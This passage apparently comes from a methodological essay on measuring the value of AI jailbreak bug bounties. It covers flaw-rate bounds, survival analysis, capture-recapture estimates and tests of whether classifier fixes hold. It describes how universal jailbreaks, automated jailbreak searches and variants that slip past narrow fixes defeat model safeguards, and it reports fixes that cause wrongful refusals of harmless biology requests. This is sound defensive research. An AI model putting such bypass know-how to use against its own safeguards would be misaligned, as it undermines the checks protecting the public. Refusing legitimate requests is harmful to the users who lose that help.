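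The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. A script can send thousands in the time a person takes to think of one good idea, so the rate of flaws found per query falls when participants automate their work. The production system received about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. Systems can also rank differently by time than by queries. The second and third systems in the table have nearly identical rates per query, but people needed less time on average to find flaws in the third. A developer should record both queries and time, as well as the computing power used if participants run their own AI systems.

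Anyone who repeats this will have trouble finding enough flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new system has half the discovery rate of an old one, a developer needs to find roughly 49 flaws in the old system and 24 in the new one. Anthropic's four campaigns found 21 in total. At the production system's rate of one flaw per 1,736 hours, finding 24 would take about 42,000 hours of attacks. The developer could reduce the hours needed by recording how long each participant takes to get an answer to each successive question. Many more people get two or three answers than get six, so this would produce far more data. However, the developer would have to assume that a safeguard that delays partial success also delays complete success.

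### What finding nothing shows

A trial without any successes is still informative if people put enough effort into it. Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). The highest rate that is still compatible with finding none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

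For the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first trial, the upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is about one per 1,575 hours. Using the low estimate of 3,242 hours, the bound is one per 1,082 hours. If the infrastructure failure counts as a success, the bound for the full 4,720 hours is about one per 995 hours.

These bounds are only partly reassuring, because the trial can't rule out a rate of one success per 1,575 hours. At that rate, a group of attackers with the same mix of skills as the participants would have a 47% chance of success after 1,000 hours, which is six months of full-time work for one person. The trial does rule out such people routinely breaking the system in a weekend, as they could with most models before classifiers.

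The constant-rate assumption is also wrong, mostly in ways that weaken the bound. One problem is that participants differ in skill. If experts contributed only 100 of the 4,720 hours, the data would be compatible with them finding a universal jailbreak every 33 hours. No bounty participant found a jailbreak of the two-stage system that answered all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer should therefore record each participant's experience and calculate a separate bound for the most skilled, since they are the best stand-in for a determined attacker.

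Learning creates a similar problem. Participants need time to understand a safeguard, so their first ten hours are probably less productive than later ones. The 4,720 hours come to about 26 per active participant, but everyone who passed all eight levels of the public challenge needed at least 33. If success was also practically impossible before the 33rd hour in the first trial, only the hours worked after that point count as evidence. For instance, if 20 people had each worked for 63 hours and everyone else had stopped before 33, there would be 600 useful hours and an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 200 hours.

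Low participation is a greater danger for a standing programme than for a short, well-publicised trial. If five people spend ten hours each on a bounty over a year and find nothing, that rules out only success rates above one per 17 hours, which is almost useless. Pay affects how many skilled people try. Anthropic calculates that a reward of $26,000 for 50 hours of work is $520 an hour, but this assumes that the participant succeeds. At the public challenge's overall rate of one full pass per 925 hours, the expected pay would be about $28 an hour. In the first trial, Anthropic paid out about $20 per estimated hour. Skilled people have better odds, but many of them can also earn good money elsewhere without the risk of getting nothing. Anthropic planned to monitor how many people were active in its bounty and to consider higher rewards or more outreach if there were too few. It should publish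 that number along with the results.

The bound also assumes that everyone who succeeds files a report, but a participant might keep a jailbreak for private use or sell it. This is another reason to search the logs for unreported successes.

### People who give up

Most participants in these trials stop without succeeding, and leaving them out makes the safeguard look easier to break than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study before it ends, accounts for these participants. If someone stops after 30 hours, their result is treated as censored, meaning the developer knows only that 30 hours was not enough.

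Suppose ten people attack a safeguard. Two quit after 10 hours, one succeeds at 20 hours, three quit at 30, one succeeds at 40, and the last three are still trying when the round closes at 50. At 20 hours, eight people are still working, and seven of them have not broken in. At 40 hours, four are still working, and three have not broken in. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies 7/8 by 3/4 to get about 0.66, so an estimated 34% of people would succeed within 40 hours if nobody gave up. The share of participants who succeeded is only 20%, and the average time to success, 30 hours, leaves out the eight who didn't succeed.

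The method assumes that people who quit were as likely to succeed later as those who carried on. That is doubtful because people often quit when they run out of ideas, which would make 34% too high. It would be too low if the best participants left for better-paid work. The developer can ask people why they stopped and calculate the extremes. The figure is 20% if none of the five who quit would have succeeded by the 40-hour mark, and 70% if all of them would have. With more participants, a regression model can compare two safeguards while adjusting for the participants' experience.

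### Other published figures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for several developers, publishes the most comparable times. Its testers are experts, so their results fill a gap that bounties leave. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. Even if each figure comes from a single attempt, the later of two equally strong systems would take that much longer to break only about one time in 41, assuming a constant rate of success. That is better evidence of a difference than Anthropic's figures for its production classifiers. However, AISI chose which pair to present and doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different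 developers.

By December 2025, when that report came out, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In 2026 it broke the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* also reports about six hours, and adds that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. The time varies between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to break.

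Expert hours are becoming a less complete measure of effort because attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the relevant effort is the computing power needed to run it, plus whatever skill it takes to set up. OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. GPU hours can't be sensibly converted into human testers' hours, so a developer should report them separately, together with the number of distinct flaws the search found.

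One way to compare automated attacks is by their cost in dollars. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran the same 1,500 attacks against four models in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200. This is another censored result, and the claim is a little too strong. If FAR.AI spent $14,200 on each model without success, the 95% lower bound on the cost is about $4,700 per jailbreak, which is still at least 17 times the cost for Gemini. Because the attacks combined publicly documented techniques, the result also provides little evidence about people who invent new ones, whom a bounty is better placed to attract.

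Developers' documents more often give refusal rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card describes it as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol. These rates would mean that an attacker needs an average of about 12 attempts against Astra and between two and three against Sol only if each attempt had an independent chance of success. In practice, attackers learn from each refusal, and one successful method may work every time. A refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks is useful for checking that a new model hasn't become worse, but it can't replace tests with people who adapt their attacks.

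Most of these figures suggest that the best safeguards have become harder to break, but none shows that bounties were responsible. AISI links the progress to extra layers of safeguards, new training methods and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks, and a bounty could have contributed only to the last of these. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so the improvement is less likely to have simply come with better models. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned their classifiers after further attacks on the old ones, and tested new designs on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked earlier systems. Anthropic's bounty may well have helped with this work, but the company's staff might have found the same weaknesses themselves, or chosen the new design because it was cheaper to run. To credit the bounty with the extra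 hours that attackers now need, Anthropic would have to know how long attackers would take to break a safeguard built without the bounty's reports.

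## Testing whether the flaws would have been found anyway

A bounty deserves credit only for flaws that the developer's other methods would not have found in the comparison period. The developer can't identify these flaws by testing the live system. Once it fixes a reported flaw, its own testers can no longer find it there, and leaving the flaw open to see whether they do would expose users and the public. Instead, the developer can fix the live system and have its own teams attack a frozen copy, which is an unchanged, isolated version of the model and its safeguards.

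### Running the comparison

1. **Freeze the target.** Before the bounty opens, the developer copies the model, its classifiers and their settings. It lists every flaw its staff already know, so that nobody counts those as new, and writes down the comparison period, the budget and the rule for matching flaws. Bounty participants and the developer's own teams attack the same version, with the same questions and pass mark.
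2. **Fix the live system at once.** A small group receives the bounty reports and fixes the flaws without waiting for the study.
3. **Hide the reports.** The internal red team and the staff who run the automated one see no reports, payouts or changes to the live safeguards. If the automated attacker draws on a library of known jailbreaks, nobody adds the bounty's submissions to it.
4. **Attack the copy on a set budget.** Both teams work until they have used up their hours and computing power, and record when they found each flaw.
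5. **Match the findings blind.** Someone outside the teams rewrites every finding in one format, removes names and dates, and shuffles them. Two judges then group the findings separately, and a third settles disagreements.

The result can depend on the internal team's budget, because the team might find nothing in a weekend but everything the bounty found if given enough hours. The right budget is whatever the developer would have spent in the comparison period if it had never opened a bounty. (Whether salaried testers would have done better with the bounty's money is a separate question about cost.) If the team records when it finds each flaw, the developer can recalculate the overlap for three months, six months or a year.

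Secrecy will probably be the hardest part. A tester who hears that outsiders have broken in knows there is something to find, even if they don't know what. Testers may also work harder than usual if they know managers will compare them with the bounty. The developer should log any leaks and check whether the testers' hours and methods resemble those of an ordinary quarter. It can check the judges by including a few findings twice in different words. Judges who fail to match these will also miss real overlaps, which makes the bounty look more useful than it was.

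### Deciding when two jailbreaks are the same flaw

Unlike most software flaws, a jailbreak has no location in the code, and two jailbreaks may share one component and differ in everything else. But engineers can test the rule suggested earlier, that two reports describe the same flaw if a single fix would block both. An engineer who has seen only the internal team's finding writes a fix on a spare copy of the system, and a colleague then tries the attack from the bounty on that copy. If the fix blocks the attack, the bounty did not find an additional flaw.

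Many jailbreaks work only some of the time, so the colleague should try each attack perhaps 20 times before and after the fix. The fix must also still allow harmless requests, since a classifier that refuses nearly everything would make all flaws look the same.

Sometimes the test works in only one direction. For example, fixing a broad weakness found by the internal team may also block the bounty's narrow attack, while fixing the narrow attack would leave the broad weakness open. To count additional flaws, the developer only needs to know whether the internal team's finding would have led to protection against the bounty's attack. To estimate the total number of flaws, the developer needs a symmetrical rule, such as requiring each fix to block the other attack.

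Software has similar cases. In 2015, researchers disclosed a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study of how often different people find the same flaw, notes that the patch for the original flaw left many of the related ones open. Under a fix-based rule, these are separate flaws, although a journalist would reasonably call them all "the Stagefright bug".

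### Estimating what everyone missed

In the invented programme, the bounty found 15 distinct flaws. Suppose the internal and automated red teams together find 20 in the frozen copy, and the judges match six of these to flaws from the bounty. Only the bounty found the other nine of its flaws, or 60% of its total. Using 0.6 for A instead of the earlier guess of one half raises the estimate of prevented incidents from 0.94 to about 1.1 a year. Because the bounty found only 15 flaws, the 95% interval around the 60% is wide, from 32% to 84%. The red teams found 14 flaws that the bounty missed, so the bounty could not have replaced them.

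The overlap can also provide an estimate of how many flaws there are in total. Ecologists use the same method, called capture and recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the population. Here the bounty had already found six of the other teams' 20 flaws, which is 30%. If the bounty found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 50:

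Total = (15 × 20) / 6 = 50

This formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is none. Chapman's version corrects most of the error:

Total = (16 × 21) / 7 − 1 = 47

The teams and the bounty found 29 distinct flaws between them (15 + 20 − 6). By Chapman's formula, about 18 remain unfound, with a standard 95% interval from about six to just over 50.

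The matching rule can change these figures even more. In the table below, judges apply three rules to the same reports from the invented programme. With a narrower rule, they split the findings into more flaws and match fewer of them.

| Matching rule | Bounty | Other teams | Shared | Additional | Chapman total | Unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 12 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 22 | 3 |
| Fix-based | 15 | 20 | 6 | 9 | 47 | 18 |
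| Narrow | 18 | 24 | 4 | 14 | 94 | 56 |

A narrow rule makes the bounty look better and the safeguards look worse, so a developer could be tempted to use a narrow rule when defending the bounty's budget and a broad one when announcing that its model is safe. The developer should choose one rule for its main result and also publish the results under at least one other.

Even with perfect matching, the estimated total will be too low if both groups find mostly the easy flaws. Suppose a safeguard has 20 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each group finds half of the easy flaws and 3% of the hard ones. Each finds about 16 flaws, and they share about five, nearly all easy. The simple formula then gives a total of about 49, but there are 220. The formula gives a low total when the overlap is high, and here the overlap is high because the shared flaws are easy to find, not because few flaws remain.

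The estimate can also be too high if people and automated attackers are good at different things, because they will find few of the same flaws. With enough data, the developer could make separate estimates for easy and hard flaws, or treat the bounty, the internal team and the automated team as three groups and use a model that allows some pairs to overlap more than others. With only 29 flaws, neither method would be precise. It is safer to treat 47 as a rough minimum, unless the groups clearly specialise. The count of nine additional flaws doesn't depend on the estimate, because it comes directly from the matching.

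### Planted flaws and single reports

A developer can also estimate how much a bounty misses by planting flaws and counting those that participants find. To plant them, the developer weakens the safeguards on a test copy that ordinary users can't reach, for instance by undoing old fixes. If participants find four of ten planted flaws, the bounty's estimated catch rate is 40%. If they caught real flaws at the same rate, the 15 they found would be out of a total of about 38. But with only ten planted flaws, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 12% to 74%, so the total could be anywhere from 20 to 123.

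Planting flaws is most useful when a bounty finds few or no real ones. It could help explain a count as low as OpenAI's six rewarded findings. If participants in a similar programme found eight of ten planted flaws and no real ones, the safeguards would probably be strong, at least against flaws like those planted. If they found no flaws of either kind, the developer would learn only that its bounty wasn't working.

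The planted flaws need to resemble real ones. If their details are already public, participants can find them by searching the internet, and if engineers invent them, they may be much easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. The developer should plant flaws of several difficulties and give the same copy to its internal team, to learn which kinds each group catches. It should also tell participants that the copy may contain planted flaws, and pay for them as if they were real, so that participants don't spend unpaid hours on a test they hadn't agreed to.

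The developer can also estimate what remains from the bounty's own duplicates. If most flaws have several finders, participants have probably found most of what they are able to find. If most have only one, there are likely to be many more. Suppose that the 24 valid reports in the invented programme came from different people, and that nine flaws had one report, four had two, one had three and one had four. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw is the number of flaws reported once divided by the number of reports, which is 9/24, or 38%. Chao's estimator uses the flaws reported once and twice to give a minimum for the number still unfound:

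Unfound ≥ 9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 10

That makes at least 25 flaws in all. But the bounty and the other teams have together found 29, so the estimate is too low. Chao's method can't account for flaws that this crowd would almost never find, which is why a second group with different skills is valuable.

Both estimates require a complete record of duplicates. If participants can't earn anything for a flaw that someone else has reported, they may not bother to report it, and too many flaws will appear to have a single finder. Fixing the flaw on the version that participants attack has the same effect, and the distortion can be large. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted 1,798 serious flaws in Chrome, of which 195 had more than one finder, and about a fifth of those had more than two. Chao's formula would put the number of unfound serious flaws at over 8,000. Some of those may exist, but Google was patching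 flaws throughout, which stopped people from reporting them again. A developer that wants to use these estimates should leave the bounty's target unchanged for the whole round and pay something for duplicates.

### Overlap in ordinary software

Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for an AI safety bounty. The closest evidence is from ordinary software security, and it suggests that outsiders find many flaws that a company's own staff would miss, at least for a while.

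Atefi and colleagues compared internal and external reports of security flaws in Chromium and Firefox. They took valid reports from the projects' public issue trackers, up to September 2022, and used email addresses, labels and comments to identify who had found each flaw. Outsiders supplied 48% of the reports for Chromium and 30% of those for Firefox. The two groups' reports differed significantly in severity, type of weakness, affected component, programming language, and whether the flaw was in a stable release or only in a development version. In Chromium, 78.9% of external reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50.1% of internal ones. In Firefox, outsiders most often reported flaws in the code that handles the structure of web pages, while Mozilla's staff most often reported flaws in part of the JavaScript engine.

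Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement internal teams. This is plausible, especially since flaws in stable releases have already got past testing during development. But a difference in the mix of flaws that insiders and outsiders report doesn't prove that the internal team would have missed any particular flaw, because it might have found the same ones later. With thousands of reports, even small differences between the groups would be statistically significant. A more direct test would count how often an insider and an outsider independently reported the same flaw.

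The share of flaws found by more than one person can mislead about how hard flaws are to find, because it also depends on how many people are looking and how long the flaws go unpatched. In the same data, that share was only 4.26% for Chromium's development versions, about half the rate mentioned earlier for stable releases. But 198 outsiders had reported flaws in development versions, compared with 1,297 for stable releases, and developers took an average of 12 days to patch development versions, compared with 81 for stable releases. Atefi and colleagues therefore conclude that the flaws in development versions are probably easier to find.

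Herr, Schneier and Morris found higher rates of overlap. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in the encryption library OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. Of all 2,679 flaws, 12.7% were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

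Their rediscovery rate for Chrome depended heavily on how they matched reports. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, gave a rate of 6.2%. The revised paper of October 2017 gives 10.8%, which it describes as about three percentage points lower than the figure in the July version. For the revision, the researchers checked Chrome's duplicates by hand. Google's automated testing system had generated many of them, and others were repeat reports by the same person. The researchers still counted a flaw as rediscovered if Google's system and an outsider had each found it, since attackers can use such tools too. Matching reports of jailbreaks is unlikely to be easier than matching reports of flaws in one browser.

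In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) reported a much lower rate. They obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group whose stock they thought resembled a government's, and checked how many of the underlying flaws outsiders had found and made public. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods, which is the source of the RAND estimate mentioned earlier, and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%. A developer could therefore greatly change the overlap it reports by choosing the comparison period after seeing the results.

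Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people reported to the software's makers, while Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that a skilled group had kept secret for its own use. But their results differ by less than their headline figures do. In a separate analysis of 127 exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, using a model in which outsiders discover flaws at a constant rate. At that rate, outsiders would find about 13% in the first year, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android. Ablon and Bogart's figure of 5.76% is a median across years, and it seems to include flaws that they left out of the separate analysis, such as those in software that nobody maintains any more.

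None of these rates is a good estimate of the overlap between the flaws found by a bounty and those found by an internal red team. Two outsiders who report the same flaw add to the rediscovery rate, even if the company's staff would never have found it. Records also miss some rediscoveries. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

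In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in a programme, but the total grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers. They take this as support for a theory that each person brings different skills and habits. If so, a crowd may find flaws that a few internal testers would miss even with more hours. However, researchers may also stop because a newer bounty offers easier money, and popular products may attract more researchers because they have more flaws to find.

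### What may not carry over to models

The low overlaps in software may overstate what a bounty adds for AI safeguards, because people who attack models and developers' red teams learn from the same public jailbreaks. Herr and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, where following well-known researchers online can reveal which product is worth attacking. This shared knowledge makes the capture–recapture total too low because the groups' searches aren't independent. The count of additional flaws is still valid, since the bounty wasn't needed to find a jailbreak that the internal team would have learned of from a public forum. The internal team should therefore keep its normal access to public sources during the study, but it shouldn't see anything that bounty participants have leaked.

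Browsers are also enormous, and many of their components require specialist knowledge. A bounty for universal jailbreaks has one narrow target, so skilled attackers may be more likely to find the same weaknesses. But people can phrase a request in so many ways that two teams might rarely find the same jailbreak. Low overlap would then be a sign that jailbreaks are abundant, rather than that the bounty is useful.

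### Better automation

As automated red teams improve, bounties are likely to add less. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites research by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable AI attackers did as well as experienced human red-teamers. It also notes that algorithms with access to a model's internal workings find strange but effective inputs that people often miss. A developer can give its own tools this access, whereas bounty participants normally don't have it. Most malicious users don't have it either, so participants may be better than those tools at finding the flaws that such users would find.

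People may keep an advantage over automation on some tasks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, particularly those that required systematic search, but manual attempts sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning or a new approach. If participants chose whether to automate, the comparison may be biased towards automation, because the people who wrote scripts could have been more skilled or might already have worked out the solution by hand.

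*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution. Open competitions attract many beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average human attempt looks weak even if the best participants are excellent. For a bounty, those best participants matter far more than the average one. The success rate per attempt also understates how well automated methods perform, because they often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do.

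Success rates also don't show whether two methods find the same flaws. If people and an automated attacker each break eight of ten systems, they may have used the same eight flaws, in which case the bounty adds nothing, or sixteen different ones, in which case it adds a great deal. Outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's classifiers where bounty participants had found none. That is a reason for caution about bounties, but it is only one case.

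The number of flaws that would be found without a bounty can change quickly, as it has for web browsers. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) recounts figures from Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search Firefox. The model identified 271 bugs for a single version of the browser, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. From 2012 to 2022, people and older tools found an average of about 38 distinct flaws a month, according to data collected by Atefi and colleagues. The 2026 figure is for fixes and the earlier one is for reports, so they aren't quite comparable, but any estimate of what Firefox's bounty added in 2022 would be a poor guide to what it adds now.

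Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is moving from finding flaws to checking, prioritising and fixing them. If an automated red team produces 2,000 possible flaws and staff have time to examine only the top 200, the developer has technically found the flaw ranked 1,500th but wouldn't fix it. A clear report of the same flaw from a bounty participant, with steps to reproduce it, might get it fixed. The judges should therefore count an internal finding as a match only if it would have ranked high enough for someone to act on it. The developer should set that cut-off before the study.

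A developer can easily update its result when its tools improve, provided it has kept the frozen copy and kept the bounty's reports out of the new tool's training data. It runs the new tool on the frozen copy and checks which of the nine additional flaws the tool finds. If the tool finds seven in a day, a future bounty for the same kind of flaw will probably add little, and the developer could instead offer rewards for flaws the tool is bad at finding. If the tool finds none, the case for paying people is stronger.

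## Testing whether the fixes hold

A bounty report reduces risk only if the developer changes something in response, and a change to a model is harder to check than an edit to ordinary code. Developers often fix a model by training it, or a classifier that guards it, on examples of the attack, and nobody can directly inspect what the system has learned from them. The retrained system may block only one wording of the attack. It may also refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack, or miss a different attack it used to catch. The fix may also be lost when the developer trains its next model.

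Software patches are less reliable than this comparison suggests. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had AI agents patch 101 known flaws and then attack the patched programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original exploit. Patches written by people can fail in the same way. A 2016 fix to plexus-utils, a Java library, stopped the reported attack but left a similar one possible until 2025. Iranmanesh and colleagues attribute such failures to judging a patch by the same evidence used to build it. If an AI developer trains a classifier on a reported jailbreak and then tests it on that jailbreak, the classifier will almost certainly pass.

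### Running the test

The developer needs two frozen copies of the system, one of which will receive the fix.

1. Reproduce the reported attack on the unfixed copy. Run it perhaps 20 times and record how often it works.
2. Apply the fix to the second copy and change nothing else.
3. Retry the original attack on the fixed copy, the same number of times.
4. Try fresh variants on the fixed copy. The people who write them know the reported attack but haven't seen the fix. They develop the variants on the unfixed copy and submit only those that work there.
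5. Run unrelated attacks on both copies as a control. If more of them get through the fixed copy, the fix has weakened another defence. If far fewer do, the whole system may simply have become stricter.
6. Send both copies the same harmless requests and compare how many each refuses.
7. Repeat the test on each new version of the model or its classifiers, and in every product that uses them.

An attempt can also fail because of a timeout or a broken connection. Iranmanesh and colleagues record such attempts as inconclusive, since a fault in the test setup can otherwise look like a successful repair.

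The variants have to work on the unfixed copy because many would fail even without the fix. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that repair a model by steering its internal activity towards refusal, using four small open models and 50 jailbreaks that had worked on each. For every jailbreak, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants. Before any repair, the models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts. A developer that tried its variants only after the fix would credit the fix with those refusals.

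Testing more variants also lets the developer rule out lower success rates. If 20 variants all fail on the fixed copy, the developer can rule out only success rates above about 14% for variants of that kind, at 95% confidence. If 100 variants all fail, the developer can rule out rates above about 3%.

An attacker who keeps adjusting might still defeat a fix that blocks every variant. In software tests reported in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. Those rounds were parts of continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials, and in at least one the attacker read the patch, which an outsider can't do with a hosted model. But outsiders can learn from what a model refuses. Government testers built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, according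 to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. After the blind variants are tested, a second team should attack the fixed copy directly for a set number of hours. The developer should report that result separately, because it depends on how long the team had. Bounty participants could do some of this work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says the company's bounty has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

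### Side effects

The control attacks should include kinds that no fix has addressed yet. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains whenever staff confirm that a new threat is getting past it. Sangfor scores each version from 0 to 100, and the score falls both when the classifier misses attacks and when it blocks harmless requests. A new version can go live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The second update raised the score on its target threat from 25 to 99, but the score on an unrelated set of attacks fell from 78.2 to 70.8. The five-point limit did not apply to that set because Sangfor had not yet trained the classifier against that kind of attack.

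Another gap in the rule is that it compares each version only with the one before, so a defence could lose nearly five points at every update without delaying a release. That didn't happen with the first threat, whose score barely moved over the next five updates. A developer can prevent such a gradual decline by also comparing each version with the best earlier score.

Wrongful refusals are easy to miss because they mostly affect requests that resemble the attack. Canesse and colleagues wrote ten harmless requests for each jailbreak, half copying its structure and half its dangerous words. One repair method lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by only 0.07 percentage points but cut the share of these harmless requests that the model answered from 97% to 71%. Another method made a model refuse 87% of the harmful prompts and answer only 28% of the harmless ones. Large developers'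 fixes may do less damage than these methods did on small models, but those developers could use the same test.

Anthropic's classifiers have a similar problem. When Anthropic retrained one on variations of earlier jailbreaks in 2025, wrongful blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A rise like that would hardly show in the overall refusal rate. If one request in a thousand concerned advanced biology, it would add less than 0.004 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report an overall rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's production system, down from 0.38% for an earlier one. The drop is good news for most users, but it reveals little about how often biologists are wrongly blocked. The developer should publish both the overall rate and the rate for harmless requests close to the attack.

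Some wrongful refusals result from a deliberate choice to widen a classifier's safety margin. Anthropic gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a larger margin than those on its other models. If a developer widens the margin while applying a fix, the retest can't separate the effects of the two changes.

A fix also has to reach every product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A repaired classifier would have made no difference there, even if it had performed well on a test copy.

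Automation is making it easier to retest every version. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red team had attacked three generations of its production classifiers, using the eight questions from its bug bounty. The red team matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and took 24 to 48 hours. The comparison covers only the strongest attacks, so a developer would still have to rerun the attacks in its stored reports to learn whether an old flaw had reopened.

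### Durable fixes in the invented programme

The bounty in the invented programme found nine additional flaws. The developer fixes all nine, and every fix blocks the original attack. Only six fixes also block the fresh variants, so only those six are durable. The other three stop little more than exact copies of the reported attacks, although the developer could truthfully announce that it had blocked every attack reported.

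Six out of nine gives F = 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.93. Using this value instead of the earlier guess of 0.5 raises the estimate of prevented incidents from about 1.1 to 1.5 a year.

The developer should calculate F from the additional flaws alone, because each factor in the formula assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the fixes held for six of the nine additional flaws and for all six flaws that the red teams also found. Then 12 of the 15 fixes, or 80%, would be durable. Applying that rate to the nine additional flaws would give 7.2 durable fixes instead of six.

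*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical model of attack and defence, shows how much broad fixes help. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and each round of testing hits one at random. If every fix blocks only the attack that testers found, blocking all 100 takes an average of 519 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and every fix blocks a whole family, the average is 29 rounds. If a fix blocks the family only two times in three, the average is 44.

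### How long repairs take

For each report, the developer should record when it arrived, when staff confirmed it, when the fix was live in every product, and when the flaw first recurred, if it did. A bounty gets credit only for the time between the fix and any recurrence. If two of the six durable fixes failed on a new model halfway through the year, the programme would get credit for the equivalent of five fixes that lasted the whole year.

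Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 has the clearest public figures on repair times. Anthropic estimated that it could often resolve a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that attacks revealing fundamental weaknesses might need new defences that take weeks to months. It also reported having effective remedies for all the vulnerabilities found by its bounty and other red-teaming. A record of individual repairs would be better evidence than these general estimates.

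Anthropic also expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Whether that is realistic depends on how long repairs take. If each repair takes ten days, the expectation holds only if new jailbreaks become public no more than once every 50 to 100 days, whereas with one-day repairs it could hold even with one every five to ten days.

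The section on rapid response in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report doesn't give a response time in days. It lists the factors that determine the response: how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the fix would require and how it would affect legitimate users. A developer should publish repair times separately for each grade of severity, since they will vary with these factors. It should also include reports that are still open, treating them as censored in the same way as attackers who gave up.

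Developers can date a recurrence only if somebody notices it. According to the same risk report, Anthropic has put less emphasis on offline monitoring, which reviews exchanges after they happen, because it had not proved actionable enough. A developer that relies less on such monitoring should rerun old attacks on a schedule, perhaps monthly.

Repairs may also become the bottleneck, and Pesoli and colleagues argue that this is happening in ordinary software. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) reports that organisations left 16% of published flaws entirely untouched, up from 12%. However, those organisations have to install other companies' patches, which a developer hosting its own model does not have to do.

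### Learning from a few reported attacks

Much of the research on fast repairs follows *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers spot new jailbreaks early and block the whole class. The researchers gave their defences one example of each of six types of attack. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar attacks per type, which the researchers used to retrain a classifier. The attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same types and more than 15-fold for variants that the classifier had not seen.

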